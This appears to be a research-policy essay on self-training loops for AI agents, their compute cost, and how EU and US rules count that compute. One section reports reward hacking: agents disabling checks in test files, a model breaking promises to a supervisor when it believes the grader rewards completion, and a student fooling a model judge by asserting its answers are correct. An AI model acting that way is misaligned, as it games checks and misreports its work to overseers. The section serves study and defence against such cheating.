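If training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, no number of rounds will let it solve problems that the original model never could. Researchers test for this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If the trained model is ahead with one attempt but not with 64, it probably became more reliable without learning to solve anything new.

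*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known case for the ceiling. It found that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training even lost some of them. Later results on mathematics agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries, the untrained model solved all 29. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights improved by 2.1 points on a single attempt, but its success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

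There is also a theoretical argument, which Lin and Xu describe before giving their own. Reinforcement learning only strengthens runs that the model produces, so it can never find a solution to which the model gives zero probability. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, though, so in practice reinforcement learning can find a solution only if it is likely enough to turn up in the number of attempts a developer can run.

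The evidence on the other side comes mostly from agents and from artificial tasks. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches collections of documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, it scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Sixteen is not many, however, and the original model might have found some of the answers it missed if it had been given sixty-four attempts.

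*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a cleaner result on a purpose-built family of programming puzzles. A model with 4 billion weights never fully succeeded on them, even in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. This makes it very hard to defend a general claim that training can't add abilities. But the puzzles are all of one kind, with 742 to practise on, and few real tasks come in such uniform families.

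Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using the same 200 questions for both. Their agent answers questions with a search tool. The hardest questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave each model 64 attempts at 100 of these questions.

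| Model | Questions solved at least once | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 40.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 | 45.5 |
| After imitating expert runs | 73 | 14.7 |

The differences Zhai and colleagues found are too small to support their conclusion that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities. The trained agent solved five questions that the original never did, and failed to solve one that the original did. If training had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five. With a single attempt, the trained agent scored slightly lower than the original, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The paper's analysis also suggests that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used.

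The contrast with imitation is more convincing. Only the agent trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine of the questions, and only the imitator could solve one, a split that is unlikely to be chance. The imitator had also lost most of its variety. However, Zhai and colleagues built the expert runs from annotated answers, so the imitator was copying a style that wasn't its own. Training a model on its own successes should disturb it less.

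A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus between the two camps. Training mostly makes a model more consistent on tasks it can already do, and is most likely to produce new behaviour on tasks it can nearly do.

Scaffolds move that edge. Zhong and colleagues' self-written advice helped most on tasks that the model had failed without it. The limit for a model trained on its own runs is therefore what it can do inside the scaffold, which may be well above what it can do alone. Gai and colleagues' student models show that training won't always reach that limit.

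Reliability also matters more than "only" suggests. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts is useless unless someone can pick out the right attempt, and most work has no test that could do so. The benefit multiplies over a long job, so an agent whose success rate per step improves from 95% to 99% would appear to an outside observer to have learned to do something new.

### When the accepted runs are cheating

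All of this assumes that passing runs actually completed the task. Agents sometimes pass without doing so, for example by rewriting the test, which researchers call reward hacking. A filter that checks only results keeps these runs along with the legitimate ones.

Repeated rounds can make a rare cheat common. Suppose 1% of a model's runs cheat and always pass, while honest runs pass 20% of the time. Cheating runs are five times as likely to get through the filter, so the odds of cheating multiply by five in each round. If the model copies the mixture of passing runs exactly and its honest work doesn't improve, cheating makes up about 5% of its runs after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. If honest runs pass 80% of the time instead, cheating reaches only about 2.4% after four rounds. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks where honest runs rarely pass, which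 are also the tasks where a developer most wants more data.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies a real case of contaminated data. The task is a number puzzle with two files, one for the answer and one for the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle or change the test to accept anything. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 training runs and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every run that passed, and 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats.

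After fine-tuning on this data, the students hardly ever cheated, so an inspection at that point would have missed the problem. After reinforcement learning with the same flawed test, one model with 7 billion weights cheated in 96% of its answers, almost always by disabling the check in the test file. Without the fine-tuning, only two of the eight models tested learned to cheat, so the few bad examples were evidently responsible. Some models resisted, including one with 8 billion weights. The runs came from a stronger teacher here, but a developer who filters a model's own runs by test results would let in cheats the same way.

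Training may also teach something broader than a particular trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns to do what its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. What the grader rewards and what developers want usually coincide, so the researchers created a conflict by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

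They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. For a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. With further training, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

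This evidence comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown the same effect for a few rounds of fine-tuning on filtered runs. Such fine-tuning is a mild form of reinforcement learning, by the gradient formula given earlier, so it applies the same pressure, but that pressure may be too weak to matter. Where it does matter, progress is harder to measure, because a model that has learned to satisfy its grader will also do well on tests that resemble the grader.

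Using another model as the verifier creates new ways to cheat. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a student first imitated answers written to satisfy a marking scheme, then trained by reinforcement learning against a model that applied such schemes. The student learned to declare that its answer was correct and met the requirements, and software flagged such claims in 75% of its answers. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for these claims alone, the student's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a second student, which had started with on-policy distillation instead, hardly changed.

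The website agent built by He and colleagues shows that a model judge can also work well. On both WebArena and the unfamiliar sites of Online-Mind2Web, the agent lost only 2.5 points when a judge replaced the true verifier. It went through five rounds of imitation, so it had far less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses than it would have had in a long reinforcement-learning run. The true verifier made errors too. Some WebArena tasks accept only an exact wording, so it rejects some correct runs, which wastes data but doesn't reward cheating.

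Filtering by a judge can change a model's behaviour for better or worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models bad habits, then trained them on answers chosen by a separate reward model. The effect depended on the habit. For models with a reward-hacking habit, misbehaviour fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. The paper recommends auditing this kind of filtering as something that alters a model's behaviour as well as its skill.

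Developers can screen a model's answers for cheating before training on them. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a loophole in the training prompts cut a model's true accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.4% to 5.7%. The researchers stopped training before cheating took over, sampled answers that the verifier accepted, and removed those whose effect on the weights looked like that of known cheats. A model fine-tuned on the remaining answers recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

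## How much computation does a round take?

Most of the computation in a round goes to running the model to produce trajectories and training it on the ones worth keeping. A developer can estimate the computation for each from the model's size and the number of tokens.

When a model reads or writes a token, each weight it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *P* active weights uses about 2*P* FLOP per token. Only active weights count because many large models use a fraction of their weights for any one token. Training on a token takes the same forward pass plus a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about 6*P* FLOP per token. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends this rule for most training.

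Let *D* be the number of tokens in the runs the developer keeps, and let *a* be their share of all the tokens in the runs generated. The developer must then have generated *D*/*a* tokens, so

update compute ≈ 6*PD* for each pass through the data

generation compute ≈ 2*PD*/*a*

If the same model generates the runs and is trained on them, *P* and *D* cancel, and the ratio of generation compute to update compute is 1/(3*a*). The two are equal when the developer keeps a third of the tokens. Generation takes about 3 times as much compute as the update at *a* = 0.1, and about 33 times as much at *a* = 0.01. Golubev and colleagues kept 9% of their software agent's runs, so the ratio for their first stage is about 4 if all runs were equally long. Training for several passes divides the ratio by the number of passes, and using a larger teacher to generate the runs raises it.

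The share *a* is smallest on tasks the model rarely solves, which are also the tasks it can learn the most from. A loop that targets harder tasks therefore uses a larger share of its computation for inference.

### What the formulas leave out

The 2*P* rule ignores attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, a detailed count by Erben and colleagues was only 7% above the simple one. Agents' runs are much longer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on training its latest models, describes runs that average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Based on the layer sizes listed in the report, attention in the larger model would add roughly 60% to the count for an unbroken run of 130,000 tokens, even though most of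 the layers compare a token with only the previous 128.

The formula for generation also assumes that the model processes each token once. But an agent calls its model dozens of times per run, and each call contains the whole history so far. Servers can cache the intermediate results from earlier calls, but if the cache fails or expires, the model has to process the history again.

Masked tool outputs still pass through the model, so *D* has to include every token in the run, whoever or whatever wrote it.

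Verification can also add computation. A test suite runs on ordinary processors and adds almost nothing to the FLOP count, but using a model to judge the runs requires more inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts verification compute separately from rollouts and updates. *Thomson* (2026) reports reserving 32 NVIDIA B200 chips for judging throughout each stage of reinforcement learning for its Thomson models.

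In some loops, updating the weights takes only a small fraction of the time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas that help a second model answer questions. To score eight sets of ideas for one problem, the second model writes 1,024 answers and a judge marks each one. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, writing answers took about 300 seconds, judging 85, and updating the weights 10.

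### Three loops

A developer who doesn't know the token counts can estimate the computation from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

He and colleagues ran five rounds of their website agent's loop on eight A100 chips in nearly 36 hours. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the total is

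8 × 36 × 3,600 × 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

Elsewhere the paper gives the compute used as about 36 A100-hours, an eighth of the 288 that eight chips would use in 36 hours. Perhaps the smaller figure was not multiplied by the number of chips. If it is right, the loop took only 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

Even with all eight chips, 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> is probably too high. Language-model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of a chip's top speed, and a web agent also has to wait for pages to load. A successful task used about 79,000 tokens. If the agent had tried each of WebArena's 812 tasks once per round, producing the runs would have taken about 4.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. More tries per task would raise this, but it would take many to close the gap.

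On the other hand, the chip count leaves out GPT-4o, which wrote the agent's skills on OpenAI's computers. He and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o accounted for about 70% of their spending. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so nobody outside the company can convert those calls into FLOP.

Together AI's CoderForge collection allows a better estimate. Its successful runs contain 6.70 billion training tokens, and training a student of 32 billion weights on them once takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The average run was 41,398 tokens long. If all 258,134 runs had that length, they contained 10.7 billion tokens. The teacher has 480 billion weights but uses only 35 billion per token, so generating the runs took about 0.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The whole round then takes about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

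The actual figure is more than three times as high, for two reasons. The best version of the student came after 3.13 passes through the data, which raises the update to 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The teacher also read much more than the formula accounts for. Its 15.64 million calls contained 452 billion tokens of input, because each call repeated the history. The cache handled 90.48% of this input, which left 43 billion tokens to process, and the teacher wrote another 2.9 billion. Generation took about 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> and the whole round about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, still excluding attention. Without the cache, generation alone would have taken 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

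AlphaGo Zero used far more compute on generation than on updates. Erben and colleagues estimate that producing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP and training on that move took about 10<sup>11</sup>, a ratio of 540. The formula 1/(3*a*) gives nearly the same ratio, 533, with *a* = 1/1,600, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose a move, each needing about one forward pass, and training on the move took the equivalent of three passes.

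In its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. At 200 moves per game, the run took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The weight updates account for 0.2% of that, so a regulator who counted only the updates would have recorded about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

### Is training cheap at the frontier?

In both language-model loops, the rounds took far less computation than pre-training the starting model. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens and its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. By the 6*PD* rule, pre-training took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for He and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model and about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Together AI's Qwen3 student. The five rounds on websites added less than 0.02% to the first figure, and the CoderForge round added 0.1% to the second.

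But these teams were training models well behind the best, and each was teaching its model one kind of work. Xiaomi's larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is more relevant because it scores about as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several agent benchmarks. It has 42 billion active weights, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, and Xiaomi trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The update took about 0.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and generating the runs took at least another 0.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. One step took about half as much compute as the simple estimate for the whole CoderForge round. Xiaomi's timeline of interruptions covers 30 steps, which would take 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute used in pre-training. These estimates leave out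 attention, the judge, and groups of runs that Xiaomi discarded because every run in the group passed or every run failed.

The $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on this stage suggests a larger number. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run from its FLOP, using the speed of NVIDIA's H800 chip and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same method can be reversed to estimate FLOP from cost. If Xiaomi paid $2 per chip-hour for similar chips and achieved 10% of their top speed, $2.6 million would buy about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 6% of pre-training. At 1% of top speed, it would buy 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. For reinforcement learning, the paper assumes 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix, so a hardware-based estimate of the compute used in this kind of training could easily be wrong by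 a factor of ten.

Chips run slowly during generation because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. In training, it processes thousands of tokens together. By the formula, generation should need a third as many operations as the update when the developer uses every run. Yet Xiaomi spent 43.8% of the money on generation, 43.5% on updates and 12.7% on the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about five times as much computing capacity for generation as for training for its open models, and about fourteen times as much for the smaller reasoning model. A loop can therefore take up a large part of a company's chips and budget while adding fairly little to its FLOP count. At the same price per hour and 25% of top speed, pre-training MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have cost about $17 million, so reinforcement learning cost about 15%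 as much but used no more than about 6% as many operations.

The table sets these loops beside pre-training runs, divided at the levels from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Total FLOP | Loops | Pre-training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | He and colleagues, five rounds: 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup>; CoderForge-sized round: 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from 30 steps: 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | |
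| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | AlphaGo Zero: 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>; MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from its cost at 10% of top speed: 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | He and colleagues' starting model: 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | | Together AI's student: 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>; MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> | | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

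The $2.6 million figure for reinforcement learning may also understate how much of MiMo's computation went into learning from agents' work, because it excludes an earlier stage in which Xiaomi trained the new model on agents' trajectories. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, from 58.4% to 72.6%. The previous version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had finished at 19.0%, so most of the gain over that version came before reinforcement learning began.

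### Estimates for other developers

Leading American laboratories publish very little about how they divide their computation, so most figures for them come from outsiders. Epoch AI estimated several of the shares below in a 2025 essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Erben and colleagues estimated the share for Llama. Cursor, the programming-tool company listed last, described its own model in *Introducing Composer 1.5*.

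| Model | Computation counted | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning | About 1% |
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning training | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| Microsoft phi-4 | Synthetic data | About 25% |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% |

These shares are not strictly comparable. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, and phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic data. Cursor doesn't give the size of its starting model. If that model was small, post-training could have used more compute than pre-training and still be modest in absolute terms. But Cursor had increased reinforcement learning twentyfold over the previous version without changing the starting model, and performance was still rising, so post-training compute is probably not always negligible.

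Epoch AI also estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a share of 10% would reach 100% within five months. The growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up a large part of a company's chips, because the company can't add chips that fast. Not all strong models follow the trend. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in October 2026, had a share of a few per cent at most.

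Research differs on how the best division of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning changes as budgets grow. In experiments on models with 50 million to 680 million weights, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that the best share rises at first and then falls. Pre-training kept the largest share in both. Both settings are far from models with trillions of weights, so the results are weak evidence about how a leading laboratory should divide its compute, and even weaker evidence about how it actually does.

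The computation used to make synthetic data is even harder to estimate, because developers often produce the data before the final training run and may reuse it for several models. For the Olmo 3 family, whose largest model has 32 billion weights, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate and filter post-training data. If the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, that would be several times 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far more than the CoderForge round used.

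Denain and Wu's spending figures show how much computing could fall outside the usual counts. They estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models, including post-training. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Each estimate is highly uncertain, and nobody outside these companies knows how much was spent on synthetic data.

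### Why the size of the loop depends on who runs it

A small loop stays far below the thresholds because its computation depends on the product of the weights, the runs and the tokens per run, and a small team has modest numbers of each. Together AI trained its student mainly to fix bugs in existing code. Xiaomi wanted a general agent, so it trained on programming, office tools, visual design and computer security, with runs about three times as long. A company at the frontier would also need harder tasks, which lower *a* and add the computation of more discarded runs. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, as pre-training had by early 2023.

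Even so, a loop needs to be very large to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by itself. MiMo-V2.6-Pro would need more than 9,000 steps at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each. A loop that used a quarter as much compute as a pre-training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would almost get there, at 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. There is also some evidence of an upper limit on loop size. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, the loops for those models took even less.

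A loop can push a model to a compute threshold even if the loop itself uses far less compute than the threshold, because the model's pre-training also counts. The model in the opening argument started at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A loop that used 25% as much compute, which is within the range of the estimates above, would bring the total to exactly 10<sup>25</sup> if the law counted generation as well as updates. If the law counted only updates, and the developer kept a tenth of the tokens and trained on them once, the loop would add less than 6% to the pre-training compute, for a total of about 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

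## Do existing laws count the computation behind the trajectories?

European Union rules count most of the computation behind the trajectories. A developer who trains a model on its own private runs should add up the computation that produced them, including the failed runs. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither state's law mentions generating training data. The European rules have exceptions, and a developer can sometimes choose a method that falls under one.

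### What goes into the European total

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model is in this class, called "with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

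The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used in training. The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in that total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the details. They are only the Commission's reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it said it could impose fines from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page for the guidelines lists no version later than July 2025.

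Providers should generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, they should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. An agent's trajectory is synthetic data in this sense, so in the earlier example of a model that solves one task in five, the developer would count all 8,000 runs, including the 6,400 that failed.

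The guidelines also list computation that providers may leave out. Five items matter for the loop:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- evaluations that only diagnose the model
- experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts at generating data

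The last item is hard to separate from the rule on discarded samples. In the one-in-five example, 168 tasks produced no successful run, so their 1,344 runs contributed nothing to training. Those runs probably count, because they belonged to a batch that yielded training data. If the developer had scrapped the whole batch because of a fault in the scaffold, the same computation would have been a failed experiment.

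The exemption for reward models covers only their training. When a model judges an agent's runs, its forward passes help select the training data, so they seem to count under the general rule. The amount can be noticeable, since Xiaomi spent 12.7% of its reinforcement-learning budget on the judge.

Compute from repeated rounds adds up, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as development of the same model, even after release. A company therefore can't reset the count by calling each round's result a new model. Providers have to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring it for as long as they develop the model.

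### Merging counts more than distilling

A developer who trains several specialist models can combine them by merging their weights, as in K2-Horizon, or by distillation, as in Step 3.5 Flash. Under the guidelines, a provider that merges the models should count the computation that trained the combined weights, but if it uses distillation, the specialists are parent models and it need not count the computation that trained them.

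Suppose a base model took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pre-train, and the developer uses a further 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train each of seven specialists. If the developer merges the specialists and counts the shared pre-training once, the total is 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold. If the developer instead distils them into the base model, the finished model could be equally capable, but the total is 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> plus the distillation itself, which is probably well under the threshold.

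The exemption for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A developer who wanted to keep a loop out of the total could therefore run most of it in specialists and distil at the end. The Commission could reply that its general rule covers all computation that contributes to capabilities, as the specialists' training clearly does, but the exemption is explicit.

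### A margin larger than most loops

Providers may use any estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For a model with a reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that margin is 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The loop in the opening argument used 1% of the model's training compute, or 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is a thirtieth of the margin.

The margin makes sense for estimates that companies must make before training starts. It also means that the rules about discarded samples will rarely change a model's legal status, and can do so only if the model is already near the threshold or the loop is very large.

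### When another company modifies the model

Many of the teams described earlier started with somebody else's model. Together AI, for example, trained its coding student from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

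The limit is relative because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would be easier to reach with a large model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit, which the Commission regards as support for innovation. Companies above the limit have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the original model was a model with systemic risk. In that case they take on all the duties for such models.

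Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pre-train, so the indicator's threshold for modifying it is about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is almost 600 times the 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP that Together AI's weight updates took. Yet the student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by roughly 23 to 36 points. That is arguably a significant change in capability, which is the Commission's actual test, but the indicator does not capture it. The guidelines call the indicator "primarily forward-looking" and acknowledge that few modifications may meet it at present.

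If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. This is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for any other general-purpose model. The second figure is surprisingly strict. If Alibaba had kept its training details secret, Together AI's limit might have fallen to about eight times the compute it used.

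The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a company takes a model that someone else trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and trains it with another 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the company added only 30% of the original compute, so by the indicator it isn't a provider and has nothing to notify. The original provider has done nothing new. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission could close the gap case by case by arguing that the model had changed significantly.

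The gap may be wider for a company that generates its own runs. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". Producing the runs may not count towards the one-third limit on that definition. A company that kept a tenth of the tokens it generated and trained on them once would use more than three times as much computation on generation as on updates, but only the updates would count. The guidelines also leave unclear whether several small modifications, by one company or a chain of them, add up.

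### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class regardless of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Of the Act's provisions, this one most directly addresses the worry about loops that use little compute, because the Commission doesn't have to show how the model got its capabilities.

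The power could be useful for a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Its training took roughly 8.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the higher estimate in the previous section, not counting some of the training on agents' trajectories. That figure is below the threshold, even though the model rivals Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several agent benchmarks. If Xiaomi offered it in Europe, the Commission might have to designate it.

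Designation takes effect more slowly than the compute threshold. A provider must notify the Commission of a model that passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, often before training has finished. So far, no similar duty applies to a model that becomes highly capable with less compute, so the Commission has to notice and assess the model itself. The provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, which could be months after the model's release. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision.

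The Commission also doesn't regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, and expects the level to rise as models improve. A small model trained on a stronger model's runs may therefore match last year's frontier models and still not qualify. If those frontier models could already do something dangerous, regulators might want to know that the capability had spread to a smaller model.

### What the Commission's experts advised

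Erben and colleagues, experts advising the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose a different test. They would count computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state.

By this test, AlphaGo Zero's search counts toward its training compute, because the games reflected how the network played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different network. The computation used to generate reusable synthetic data doesn't count. A collection of worked mathematics problems can train any number of models, so Erben and colleagues compare it to an ordinary data set, which nobody adds to a model's training compute.

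It is unclear whether an agent's own runs count as reusable data. The current model determines which runs succeed, but the runs can also train other models, as the open collections of coding runs show. Erben and colleagues work through a similar case, the preference training of Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Several models, including the one in training, answered a set of questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers sorted them into pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues class the answers, grades and pairs as reusable and leave the computation behind them out of the count, although the model in training wrote some of the answers. A coding agent's runs, graded by a test suite and filtered, look much the same.

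Yet their guidance on measurement includes reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs determine its next training data. A developer who generated 8,000 runs for GRPO would therefore count the computation used to generate them, but one who saved the successes from the same runs and fine-tuned on them probably wouldn't. This distinction is hard to defend, because fine-tuning on fresh successes moves the weights in the same direction as the textbook form of reinforcement learning. It could also change the total considerably, since generating the runs in the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' training took about four times as much computation as the update.

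Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation, which pulls against their advice. The Commission followed the preamble.

Their other proposal would spare developers from tracking small items in detail. If all such items together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, the developer could certify this and leave them out. They chose 20% because they consider anything smaller to be within the error of compute estimates. The two main estimation methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and taking the geometric mean of the two leaves a discrepancy of about 18%, which they rounded up.

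This would exempt most of the loops in the previous section. It could also hide a model that had passed the threshold. A developer with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of tracked computation could have used another 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> without exceeding 20% of the total, which would then be 1.12 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a modest amount of post-training can greatly improve particular skills. They would let the regulator demand a full count of any technique that looked risky, but the regulator would have to know about the technique to use that power.

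They also suggest raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, so the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A loop would then need ten times as much compute to make the same difference.

### Can anyone trace the computation?

Developers can object that much of this computation is impossible to trace. Erben and colleagues, who built on measurement guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, point out that nobody can reliably tell from a finished data set which parts a model wrote, let alone which model. They add that developers discard different numbers of samples. One may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so two similar examples can differ tenfold in the computation behind them.

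Computation is even harder to count for closed models, because a customer who buys answers from one sees neither the hardware nor the number of weights. UltraFeedback, a data set for preference training, used 17 models, many of them closed. Erben and colleagues also warn against treating a company that generates data itself differently from one that buys it.

These are good reasons not to reconstruct the history of every data set on the internet. The Commission agrees, and it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public data.

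These reasons are much weaker grounds for exempting own-run training. The developer knows the model's size, runs it on hardware it owns or rents, and can log every token generated, so it doesn't have to estimate the total from the tokens it kept and a guessed rejection rate. Together AI published its token counts, and Xiaomi published a breakdown of its spending.

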